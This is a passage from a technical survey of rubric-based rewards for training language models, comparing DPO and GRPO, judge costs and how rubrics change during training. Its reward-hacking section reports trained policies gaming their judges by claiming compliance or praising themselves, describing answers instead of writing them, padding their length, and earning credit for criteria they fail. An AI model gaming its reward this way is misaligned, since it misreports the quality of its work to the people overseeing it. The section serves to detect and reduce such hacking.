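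Comparing every pair is expensive. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so 13 active criteria require 364 comparisons for each prompt.

The best interval probably depends on the task and the policy, which is a reason to use the scores to decide when to renew, rather than renewing after a fixed number of steps. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* sorts groups of answers into those with a useful signal, those whose answers are too alike, and those where the rubric has failed. It trains the policy on the useful groups and saves the rubric failures. When saturation persists, it pauses the policy and trains the rubric generator on the saved cases until the generator stops improving. *EvoRubrics* instead trains the generator and the policy together within every step.

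Watching for saturation won't reveal a problem that the rubric doesn't cover. To find such a problem, someone has to read new answers or have a model compare them.

### Separating a better rubric from more training

As with iterative DPO, a policy may improve after a rubric change simply because it trained for longer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *RUBRICOPT*, although they use a rubric in an unusual way. Their rubric is a short text about eight general qualities, such as completeness and factual grounding, and is the same for every prompt. They show it to the policy alongside the preference pairs during DPO, less often as training goes on. It doesn't affect which answer in a pair counts as better.

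After a round of training, the policy answers benchmark questions without the rubric. It then reviews its failures and traces them to the eight qualities. If the rubric already covers a failure, its wording stays the same. Otherwise the policy proposes an edit, and a program rejects edits that are too large, lack evidence or lose the original meaning.

In the main test, the policy changed only the rubric's text on factual grounding, which had been vague about what counts as common knowledge. The researchers then ran a second round twice from the same model, with the same pairs and settings, once with the old rubric and once with the edited one.

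| Model | BBH (reasoning) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 14.96 | 6.93 | 53.0 | 3.727 |
| Second round, old rubric | 18.05 | 6.42 | 54.6 | 3.781 |
| Second round, edited rubric | 17.80 | 6.83 | 54.5 | 3.836 |

The extra training improved the reasoning score, and the edit made it slightly worse. Without the run that kept the old rubric, the net gain of nearly three points would have seemed to come from the edit. On MT-Bench, the extra training lowered the score, and the edit made up for most of the loss. These differences are small and come from single runs, and the policy had seen feedback on some of the test questions. Still, every study of changing rubrics would be more convincing with a control run that keeps the old rubric.

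### What happens to old scores and pairs

Changing a rubric makes scores from different steps hard to compare. Suppose every apology email meets all four criteria, and the developer replaces the one about the discount with a new criterion that only half the emails meet. The average score drops from 1.00 to 0.83, although the emails are the same. *DRACO* reports average scores of 66.9% and 74.2% for runs with changing rubrics, and 94.8% and 95.8% for runs with fixed ones. *DRACO*'s model scored 91.3% on the fixed rubrics, although it had never trained on them.

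Developers therefore need some criteria that never change, at least for testing. In their survey of rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues suggest keeping broad requirements such as factuality and safety stable, and adjusting only the detailed criteria for each prompt. For the email, it would make sense to keep the hard rules fixed and let the style criteria change.

*RubricArmor* (2026) avoids the problem by improving the rubric before training. It simulates how a policy might exploit the rubric, adds criteria to catch the faults it finds, and then keeps the rubric fixed. This can catch some faults before the policy learns them, whereas revisions during training can address only what the policy has already written. But a simulation may not predict what the policy will do after a thousand updates, so the two approaches work best together.

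GRPO discards old answers, so a new rubric affects only current and future groups. DPO keeps its pairs, and a new criterion can reverse which answer is preferred. Suppose the policy wrote only the courier draft and the long draft, which scored 0.767 and 0.667, so the courier draft became the chosen answer. The developer then notices that the courier draft also promises free delivery, and adds a criterion with a weight of 1.0 that the email offers nothing beyond the discount. Out of a new total of 4.0, the courier draft now scores 2.3 (0.575) and the long draft scores 3.0 (0.75). Training on the old label again would teach the policy to make promises that the shop can't keep.

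Relabelling after adding a criterion takes fairly little compute if the developer has saved a verdict for each criterion, because the judge needs to check only the new one. If the judge gave a single overall rating, it has to rate every answer again.

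## Choosing between DPO and GRPO for the same rubric reward

At least four papers have trained a model with both DPO and GRPO on the same evaluator's rewards, and neither method is clearly better. With rubric rewards, the two usually score within about a point of each other on instruction following. GRPO tends to do better on open-ended chat, while DPO has been steadier. The choice of evaluator has often mattered more than the choice of method. Most of the comparisons also change something besides the method.

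### Four evaluators under both methods

Liu and Wang ran the broadest comparison, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 21,627 prompts, about three quarters of them instruction-following tasks and the rest open-ended chat. Each of four evaluators supplied the reward for one DPO run and one GRPO run. Two are versions of ReVeR that share a judge. ReVeR (SFT) uses the distilled rubric generator, and ReVeR (G-RL) uses the generator after reinforcement learning.

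In the table, the IFEval column averages four accuracy measures, and the Arena-Hard column averages the scores with and without style control. MulDimIF is another test of how well models follow instructions with several constraints.

| Evaluator | Training | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 77.0 | 33.7 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM | DPO | 78.9 | 35.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 | 55.1 |
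| Rubric-RM | GRPO | 80.0 | 34.0 | 51.3 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | DPO | 80.3 | 34.0 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | GRPO | 73.8 | 35.4 | 39.3 | 58.8 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR (SFT) | DPO | 81.7 | 36.7 | 58.7 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| ReVeR (SFT) | GRPO | 81.1 | 34.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR (G-RL) | DPO | 82.3 | 36.4 | 56.5 | 54.3 | 57.4 |
| ReVeR (G-RL) | GRPO | 80.9 | 37.8 | 55.6 | 55.3 | 57.4 |

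DPO and GRPO average about the same with two of the four evaluators, and DPO averages higher with the other two. The only large gap is with Rubric-ARM, where the GRPO policy learned to exploit the judge. Excluding that run, the methods differ by at most 1.3 points, while changing the evaluator under DPO changes the average by up to 2.8 points.

The results differ by benchmark, which the averages don't show. DPO did at least as well as GRPO on MulDimIF with every evaluator, but GRPO did better on Arena-Hard with three of the four. A developer who wants a model to follow exact instructions could therefore draw a different conclusion from this table than one who wants a better general assistant.

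Liu and Wang also used the ReVeR reward without training, by sampling 16 answers from the original model and keeping the one with the highest score. This method scored 85.1 on IFEval and 60.3 on MulDimIF, higher than any trained policy in the table, so the reward could improve answers more than either DPO or GRPO training did. It needs 16 answers and 16 judgements for every request, which is too much for a busy chatbot but may be fine for a task with few requests.

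### Single-round DPO, iterative DPO and GRPO

Xu et al. and Jiang et al. trained the same base model with one round of DPO, with iterative DPO and with GRPO. Each cell below lists the scores in that order.

| Evaluator | IFEval | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 / 80.8 / 81.0 | 47.1 / 52.0 / 56.2 | 42.5 / 44.0 / 44.8 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 / 80.3 / 80.7 | 49.1 / 51.4 / 50.9 | 45.7 / 45.5 / 49.3 |
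| Rubric-ARROW before reinforcement learning | 78.0 / 78.8 / 79.0 | 40.7 / 42.7 / 51.4 | 42.1 / 42.1 / 44.9 |
| RIFL | 79.4 / 79.7 / 78.6 | 43.2 / 45.6 / 47.8 | 41.1 / 42.4 / 42.4 |

(For Rubric-ARROW before reinforcement learning, the paper prints an iterative DPO average of 79.4 on IFEval, but the four scores behind it average 78.8.)

The choice of method hardly affects IFEval scores, with DPO, iterative DPO and GRPO scoring within 1.1 points of each other for each evaluator. On AlpacaEval, GRPO beats a single round of DPO with all four evaluators, by 1.8 to 10.7 points. GRPO's longer answers explain much of this lead, which shrinks to 1.3 to 3.6 points after adjustment for length. Iterative DPO closes most of the adjusted gap with Rubric-ARM and all of it with RIFL, but none of it with either version of Rubric-ARROW.

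This agrees with the Arena-Hard results above, so GRPO's advantage on open-ended chat is probably real. One likely reason is that GRPO trains on answers the model generates during training, which also helped DPO in earlier experiments without rubrics. But GRPO may also be better at exploiting the preferences of language-model judges, which also grade AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In Liu and Wang's Rubric-ARM run, GRPO raised the Arena-Hard score by 9.1 points without style control but by only 2.5 with it.

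Some rows in these papers can't be used to compare DPO with GRPO, even though they list scores for both. Jiang and colleagues report AlpacaEval scores of 44.8 for DPO and 50.5 for GRPO with the Skywork reward model. They copied the DPO score from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, which used a 27-billion-parameter version of Skywork. Their own experiments used a newer 8-billion-parameter version, so the reward model seems to have changed along with the method.

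Xu and colleagues' paper and Liu and Wang's both report results for Rubric-ARM, so comparing them gives a rough test of how well each result reproduces. With DPO, the IFEval average rose to 80.4 in one paper and 80.3 in the other. With GRPO, it rose to 81.0 in one and fell to 73.8 in the other.

The training settings may explain this. For DPO, both teams used the same learning rate, batch size, $\beta$ and weight on the extra term that raises the probability of the chosen answer. For GRPO, Liu and Wang used twice the learning rate and a tenth of the KL penalty, so their policy could move further from the starting model. These results suggest that GRPO needs more careful tuning, but they don't prove DPO is more robust, because neither team changed DPO's settings by a similar amount.

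### R3 and the calibration explanation

*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that DPO was generally stronger and more stable than GRPO. Its reward models take a rubric and an answer, then write out their reasoning and give a score. The paper calls them "rubric-agnostic" because a user can supply any rubric without retraining them.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with rewards from two R3 models and tested it on MT-Bench (scored out of 10) and WildBench. The starting model scored 5.75 on MT-Bench. Its WildBench score was 15.70 in the DPO experiments but 12.66 in the GRPO experiments, so the last column gives the change from the starting score for the same method.

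| R3 model | Training | MT-Bench | WildBench | Change on WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | DPO | 6.13 | 21.67 | +5.97 |
| 8B | GRPO, 4 answers | 5.66 | 18.72 | +6.06 |
| 8B | GRPO, 8 answers | 5.82 | 21.19 | +8.53 |
| 8B | GRPO, 16 answers | 6.07 | 22.68 | +10.02 |
| 14B | DPO | 6.20 | 23.45 | +7.75 |
| 14B | GRPO, 4 answers | 5.83 | 15.87 | +3.21 |
| 14B | GRPO, 8 answers | 5.78 | 19.32 | +6.66 |
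| 14B | GRPO, 16 answers | 5.87 | 18.65 | +5.99 |

With the 14-billion-parameter reward model, DPO did better than GRPO on both benchmarks at every group size, which supports the paper's conclusion. Results with the 8-billion-parameter reward model were mixed. DPO was slightly better on MT-Bench, but GRPO with 16 answers scored higher on WildBench. Relative to each experiment's starting score, GRPO gained more on WildBench at every group size.

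Anugraha and colleagues attribute GRPO's weaker results to poor calibration, meaning the sizes of the scores aren't reliable. That would hurt GRPO more than DPO, which uses only the order of the scores.

One detail in their results fits this explanation. The 14-billion-parameter reward model picks the preferred answer more accurately than the smaller one, scoring 84.2% against 81.4% on the benchmark RM-Bench. It produced the better policy under DPO, but under GRPO its policy scored lower on WildBench at every group size. In Liu and Wang's results, Rubric-ARM likewise ranks answers more accurately than Rubric-RM, and it did slightly better under DPO but much worse under GRPO. Ranking accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how well a reward will work in GRPO.

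Still, calibration is only a plausible explanation. Anugraha and colleagues didn't repeat the GRPO runs with recalibrated scores, and their two reward models also differed in the amount of training data and the number of parameters trained. R3 gives single answers whole-number scores, typically from 1 to 5, so many answers in a group must tie. A weighted rubric usually gives finer scores and may produce fewer ties.

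The comparison is also weaker evidence about per-prompt rubrics than the paper's title suggests. For the pairwise part of the reward models' training data, the researchers filled in rubric templates with three alternative wordings. For single answers, they reused existing rubrics or had GPT-4.1 mini write task-specific ones about qualities such as helpfulness. These rubrics are closer to general standards than to a list of what one particular email must contain. The DPO runs also used an existing preference dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, while the GRPO runs used answers the policy generated during training.

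Anugraha and colleagues also tested REINFORCE++, another online method, which hardly changed the WildBench score. They take this as a sign that comparing answers within a group is especially useful when a language model supplies the reward.

### What changed besides the method

In Liu and Wang's GRPO runs, the pairwise evaluators kept the online rewards from their original papers. Rubric-ARM compared eight answers with each other to pick the best and worst for DPO, but compared each answer with the policy's greedy answer for GRPO. The reward and the comparison answers therefore changed along with the training method. The drop from 55.5 to 51.8 is evidence against that whole GRPO setup, but it doesn't show how GRPO would have done with a different reward from the same judge.

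The ReVeR runs are a cleaner test because both methods used the same pointwise scoring rule, but the two setups still differed in several ways.

| ReVeR (SFT) runs | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled per prompt | 8 | 6 |
| Judgements per answer | 2 | 1 |
| Judgements in total | about 346,000 | about 130,000 |
| Answers available for training | about 41,000 | about 130,000 |
| Policy updates | about 320 | about 540 |

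DPO used 2.7 times as many judgements as GRPO and averaged two scores per answer, which made its rankings less noisy. GRPO had more updates and trained on about three times as many answers. These differences could favour either method overall.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO used more judge calls than DPO. One round of DPO needed two calls per prompt, one for each order of the two answers. GRPO needed twelve, because it compared six answers with the greedy answer in both orders. GRPO did better in these experiments, while DPO did at least as well on average in the other paper, where it had more judgements. Neither paper gives both methods the same number of judge calls, which a fair test would require.

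The benchmark scores aren't comparable between papers either. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 42.8 on style-controlled Arena-Hard in Xu and colleagues' table, which takes the figure from an earlier paper, and 53.1 in Liu and Wang's. Measured from these baselines, DPO with Rubric-ARM appears to gain 16.7 points in Xu and colleagues' paper and 0.3 in Liu and Wang's. The two papers also cite different sources for IFBench, on which the model scored 28.2 and 33.7 before training.

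Many of the gaps are also small enough to be noise. None of the four papers reports how much scores vary between training runs. Liu and Wang trained each policy once and averaged several evaluations of it, and the other three papers give a single figure for each policy. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a one-point difference in prompt accuracy amounts to five or six prompts. With accuracy near 76%, the choice of prompts alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.8 points. Testing both policies on the same prompts cancels some of this error, but a one-point lead from one run is still weak evidence.

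The three papers on rubric evaluators aren't fully independent, since they share two authors, Tianci Liu and Haoyu Wang, and all train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. R3 comes from a different team and uses a different policy, but its rubrics are less specific. A pattern across all four papers would be fairly convincing, but so far GRPO clearly leads on chat only in the first three.

### How many judge calls each method needs

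People often assume that GRPO needs far more judging than DPO. Whether it does depends on the setup. With a pointwise judge, the numbers of calls are

$$C_{\mathrm{DPO}} = R \cdot P \cdot N \cdot m \cdot c, \qquad C_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = T \cdot B \cdot G \cdot m \cdot c$$

For DPO, $R$ is the number of rounds, $P$ the number of prompts and $N$ the number of answers per prompt. For GRPO, $T$ is the number of steps, $B$ the number of prompts per step and $G$ the group size. In both, $m$ is the number of times the judge scores each answer, and $c$ is the number of calls each scoring takes. $c$ is 1 if the judge scores the whole rubric at once, or $K$ if it scores each of the $K$ criteria in a separate call.

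Suppose the shop has 10,000 prompts like the apology email, each with four criteria, and the judge makes one call per criterion.

| Method | Calculation | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2 answers | 10,000 × 2 × 4 | 80,000 |
| Iterative DPO, 3 rounds of 2 answers | 3 × 10,000 × 2 × 4 | 240,000 |
| DPO, 8 answers | 10,000 × 8 × 4 | 320,000 |
| GRPO, 250 steps of 40 prompts, 8 answers | 250 × 40 × 8 × 4 | 320,000 |

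With eight answers per prompt, one pass of GRPO takes as many judge calls as DPO. DPO can go through its pairs a second time without new judging, while a second pass of GRPO doubles the number of calls. Trying three learning rates still takes 320,000 calls with DPO, but 960,000 with GRPO.

GRPO's judge calls are also harder to schedule. The judge has to stay loaded throughout training, and unless the system overlaps judging with training, training pauses until the scores arrive. DPO's judging can run whenever machines are free, and the developer can inspect the verdicts before training on them.

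### How long judging takes

Judging answers for DPO can still be very slow. RLCF sampled each score 25 times for 260,000 answers, which would be 26 million samples if each checklist had four criteria. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 hours with 3 samples per score. Using 88% fewer samples cut the time by only 65%, probably because the judge still has to read every prompt, answer and criterion.

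A GRPO run on 20,000 prompts with groups of eight produces 160,000 answers. At the same speed, scoring them would take about 57 hours with 25 samples and 20 hours with 3.

Smaller evaluators are much faster. Xu and colleagues timed Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM on 100 prompts, and Jiang and colleagues later timed Rubric-ARROW. The other times in the table come from the OpenRubrics paper. JudgeLRM gives a verdict without a separate rubric, while RRM and RM-R1 reason at length before giving a verdict.

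| Evaluator | Seconds for 100 samples |
|---|---|
| JudgeLRM, 7B | 25.7 |
| Rubric-ARROW, 8B | 28.4 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | 33.5 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | 105.1 |
| RRM, 7B | 203.4 |
| RM-R1, 7B (Qwen version) | 260.4 |
| RM-R1, 14B (DeepSeek version) | 382.0 |

Xu and colleagues explain that Rubric-RM is slower than Rubric-ARM because it usually writes longer rubrics. The two models are the same size, so a developer can save a lot of time by keeping the rubric and the verdicts short.

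With 20,000 prompts, Xu and colleagues' setup would need 40,000 judge calls for one round of DPO and 240,000 for GRPO. At the measured speeds, Rubric-ARM would take about 4 hours for DPO and 22 for GRPO, while Rubric-RM would take about 12 and 70. The true times should be shorter, because larger batches use the hardware more efficiently and each rubric has to be written only once.

ReVeR's judge probably takes longer per answer, since it reasons and runs programs. The larger model it learned from wrote a median of 3,100 tokens per judgement. If ReVeR's judge writes about as much, the DPO run above needed roughly a billion tokens of judging and the GRPO run about 400 million.

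Anugraha and colleagues measured the training time of both methods on four H100 GPUs. DPO took about 4 hours. GRPO took 16 hours with 4 answers per prompt, 35 hours with 8, and 88 hours with 16. The longest GRPO run took about 22 times as long as DPO. With the 8-billion-parameter reward model, it scored one point higher than DPO on WildBench and slightly lower on MT-Bench, so the extra training time would be hard for a small team to justify.

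Training times can be misleading if they leave out the judging. RLCF's grading, with 25 samples per score, took 736 GPU-hours, about twice the GPU-hours of the longest GRPO run in *R3*. This shows that judging can make even offline training require a lot of compute, but it isn't a comparison of DPO and GRPO because the models and datasets were different.

### Matching the method to the situation

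Cost and calibration are both reasons to start a project with DPO. The best reason to go beyond one round is that the policy may need to explore. Suppose only 2% of the starting policy's emails take responsibility without blaming the courier. With eight samples per prompt, only 15% of prompts would have such an email, and offline DPO is limited to those emails. If iterative DPO or GRPO raises the rate to 10% partway through training, 57% of new groups of eight will contain one, so the policy can learn faster as it improves. If the rate starts at zero, none of the three methods helps without a better prompt or an example.

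Most developers can sensibly start with one round of DPO, inspect the results, and then try a second round with fresh answers. GRPO is worth the extra work when open-ended quality matters most and someone has checked that the score gaps are meaningful. The table gives more specific starting points and shows how well the evidence supports each one.

| Situation | Method to try first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
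| Judging is expensive, or the developer needs to try many training settings | DPO | Reasoning: DPO can reuse stored verdicts |
| The budget allows two or three rounds of judging | Iterative DPO | Experiment: chat scores usually rose, though extra training may explain part of the gain |
| The judge ranks answers well, but nobody has tested the spacing of its scores | DPO or iterative DPO | Mostly reasoning: one of the two R3 reward models fits this clearly |
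| The judge is pointwise and its score gaps are reliable | GRPO or iterative DPO | Experiment for pointwise judges: the methods were close. Reasoning for the value of reliable gaps |
| The judge is pairwise | DPO or iterative DPO | Experiment, but mixed: with Rubric-ARM, DPO helped in both papers, while GRPO helped in one and did harm in the other |
| Exact instructions matter most | DPO | Experiment: GRPO rarely did better, and only by small margins |
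| Open-ended chat matters most | GRPO, with checks on length and style | Experiment: GRPO usually scored higher than one round of DPO |
| The starting policy rarely writes a good answer | Iterative DPO or GRPO | Reasoning, with support from experiments that didn't use rubrics |

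## How rubric rewards go wrong and how to check for it

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better answers, which is called reward hacking. It can mislead the judge about a criterion, as an apology email may do by ending with "This email takes full responsibility." It can also meet every criterion while getting worse at something the rubric leaves out, such as when the email meets all four criteria but promises free delivery. A better judge would help only with the first problem.

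### Claiming to comply

In Liu and Wang's GRPO run with Rubric-ARM's rewards, the policy learned to say that its own answers were good. The table gives prompt-level accuracy on IFEval and how many of the 541 answers end with a summary or self-assessment.

| Policy | Such endings | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
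| Rubric-ARM, DPO | not reported | 73.9 | 79.5 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
| Rubric-ARM, GRPO | 133 | 63.4 | 75.4 | 62.0 | 55.6 |
| ReVeR (SFT), GRPO | 15 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

Of the 133 endings, 56 explicitly claimed that the answer followed the instructions, compared with one before training. On MulDimIF, the policy failed 63% of the constraints on capital letters, up from 4%. Judged only by the ordinary Arena-Hard score, this policy would have looked like the best in the table.

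Loose scoring also checks each answer with its first line, last line, or bold and italic marks removed. Scores here are 12 points higher with loose scoring, so the policy often followed the instruction and then broke it with something it added. For example, a 95-word email followed by a 20-word note about its brevity can exceed a word limit that the email alone meets.

A program that counts words resists this trick because the claim affects the count only by adding its own words. A judge that only reads the response may accept the claim as true. With ReVeR's judge, which can run programs, no policy produced more than two explicit claims on IFEval. But programs aren't the whole explanation, because Rubric-RM's judge doesn't use them and its GRPO policy produced only one claim, even though it failed 34% of the capital-letter constraints. Programs also can't check some claims, such as a claim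 that an email is warm.

The DPO policy trained with Rubric-ARM improved on strict IFEval and barely changed on Arena-Hard. One likely reason is that its pairs came from the starting policy's answers, which rarely ended with a self-assessment. At a rate of 10 in 541, only about 14% of prompts would have one such ending among eight samples. GRPO keeps sampling from the updated policy, so a habit that earns reward becomes more common and is rewarded more often. But the DPO and GRPO runs also used different comparisons and settings, so they don't show that DPO is immune to this problem. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, DPO with the Skywork reward model widened the gap between loose and strict accuracy from 2.5 points to 7.8, which could be a milder form of the same problem.

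Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's bias towards self-praise is enough to make a policy learn to praise itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on ordinary rubric scores, but deliberately introduced the bias by having a second judge add 0.5 to the reward of any answer that praised itself. After training on instruction-following prompts, the policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus and 31.7 before training. But on Arena-Hard, which is graded by a language model, it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 without the bonus.

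Self-praise became a habit only at around step 480, so a shorter run would not have revealed the problem. When the bonus rewarded certain words instead, the policy began exploiting it at around step 116. Wang and colleagues found that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tends to appear in good answers. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, which probably delayed its discovery. In two of their eight settings, the policy never discovered the bias.

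### Describing the answer instead of writing it

RLCF's early policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. For the shop's request, such a policy might reply, "A short, warm email that apologises for the delay, offers 10% off and does not blame the courier." A careless judge could pass this reply on every criterion because it is under 100 words and mentions everything in the rubric, but it isn't an email the shop could send.

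The sign of this problem is a high score on text that nobody could use as it stands. RLCF used the universal criterion described earlier to address it. A developer can make that criterion more specific to a task, for example "The reply is an email that the shop could send without changes." RLCF's version combines directness, relevance and tone in one item, and judges tend to pass answers that meet only part of a combined criterion.

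### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger models from different companies checked the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated an exploitation rate:

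$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge passes it now but failed it at the previous check. Suppose the judge newly credits the policy's emails for warmth (weight 0.3) and for not blaming the courier (weight 0.7), but the stronger models all fail the emails on the second criterion. The exploitation rate is then 0.7.

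With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts, so by the end most of the policy's newly gained credit was unearned. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their main experiment, which is a reason for some caution about how much of that reward reflected better answers.

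The most common mistake, at 33% of cases, was to pass a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Judges also inferred statements that the answer never made, or accepted a mention of the general topic instead of the specific claim. Each type of mistake made up nearly the same share for both judges, although the weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes overall. The problem with two-part criteria is a good reason to split the email rubric's third criterion, which combines taking responsibility with not blaming the courier. "We take full responsibility, although our delivery partner has had a difficult week" meets only the first part.

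A stronger judge is the obvious remedy, but it costs more at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* keeps the cheap judge and removes random criteria from the rubric during training. For instance, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized" gains nothing from the summary on steps that leave out that criterion. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the trained model on outside benchmarks.

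| Stronger judge's score | Best during the run | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

While the medical policy trained with the full rubric declined, GPT-4o-mini's score for it kept rising, to 72%. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In both domains, the best checkpoint with the full rubric beat the later average with dropout, so stopping training at that checkpoint would have helped more than dropping criteria. The best checkpoint's result is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose it using the same test scores. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Dropout also suits long rubrics better than short ones, because it always keeps at least three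 criteria and so could remove only one of the four in the email rubric.

### Better on the list, worse overall

A more accurate judge doesn't protect qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the same model before training. Their three strong models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

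The likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward an answer for including things. In the rubrics that the researchers classified, criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about being correct or avoiding something carried 8.6%. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the second. Listing facts that an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational, and they didn't test the explanation by training on rubrics with more prohibitions.

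*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

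| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training with the weighted sum improved coverage but halved appropriateness. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. A weighted sum adds points for a reminder to drink water just as it does for a correct decision about urgency, and the reminder is much easier to write.

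Grouping criteria makes that trade harder, because an answer gets a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose one group in the email rubric, weighted 1.7, covers the discount and not blaming the courier, and another, weighted 1.3, covers length and warmth. The clean draft still scores 1.00, but the courier draft drops from 0.767 to 0.433, the long draft scores 0.567 and the cold draft scores 0. The average is 0.50, so GRPO would make the courier draft less likely, whereas the weighted sum made it slightly more likely. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

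These results are good evidence against the plain weighted sum, and they agree with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that training on one overall score produced the better policy. But they don't show that the sum is the main problem. The best alternative recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness. On science prompts, regrouping the original criteria helped much less, and on writing prompts the weighted sum improved appropriateness. Missing criteria and poor aggregation probably both contribute, and a developer can fix either one without fixing the other.

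Growing answer length is a warning sign. Shan and Shao call it verbosity exploitation when a policy pads its answers to seem complete. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers became 2.8 times as long with the strong judge and 4.1 times as long with the weak one. In *Rubric Dropout*, every answer from the science policy trained on the full rubric eventually hit the length limit. Yet shortening the answers by 42% on average hardly helped (third row of the table), because the policy still chose the wrong things to say.

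Rubrics can also easily omit safety, which may be why RLCF's checklists did so poorly on safety questions. A rubric written from a request describes how to fulfil it. If the shop asked for an email falsely telling a customer that the parcel had been stolen, a faithful rubric would reward a convincing lie, and a polite refusal would fail nearly every criterion. Developers therefore need separate safety data and tests, and a safety requirement that other criteria can't outweigh.

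### Telling the best answers apart

Even a complete rubric can stop working once the policy writes good answers, if it can't tell which are best. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes among the highest-scoring answers cause most of the damage. They use the same exact solution that DPO starts from, in which training multiplies an answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 before training, the average true quality afterwards is

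$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer that the reward scores at $u$. The exponential gives high-scoring answers far more weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth gets 63% of the total weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%. A reward that ranks bad answers wrongly therefore does little harm, while one that reverses the top few per cent makes the policy worse as training continues. The derivation assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal scores, which no real judge manages, but the conclusion about the top should hold more widely.

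Their remedy is to refine the rubric on excellent answers:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt, and stronger models supply a pool of answers.
2. The current rubric scores the pool, and the program selects the top two answers.
3. GPT-4.1 identifies what distinguishes the two and adds or sharpens criteria accordingly.
4. The process repeats with the new rubric.

In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the new rubric required a recommendation for urgent imaging, which only one made.

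Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each kind of rubric. The first two columns give each policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B, in percent. The last column gives how often the rubric picked the better of two strong answers, counting ties as mistakes.

| Rubric | Health | Finance | Accuracy on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 |
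| One pair of excellent answers | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| Four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Four pairs, from more varied models | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 |

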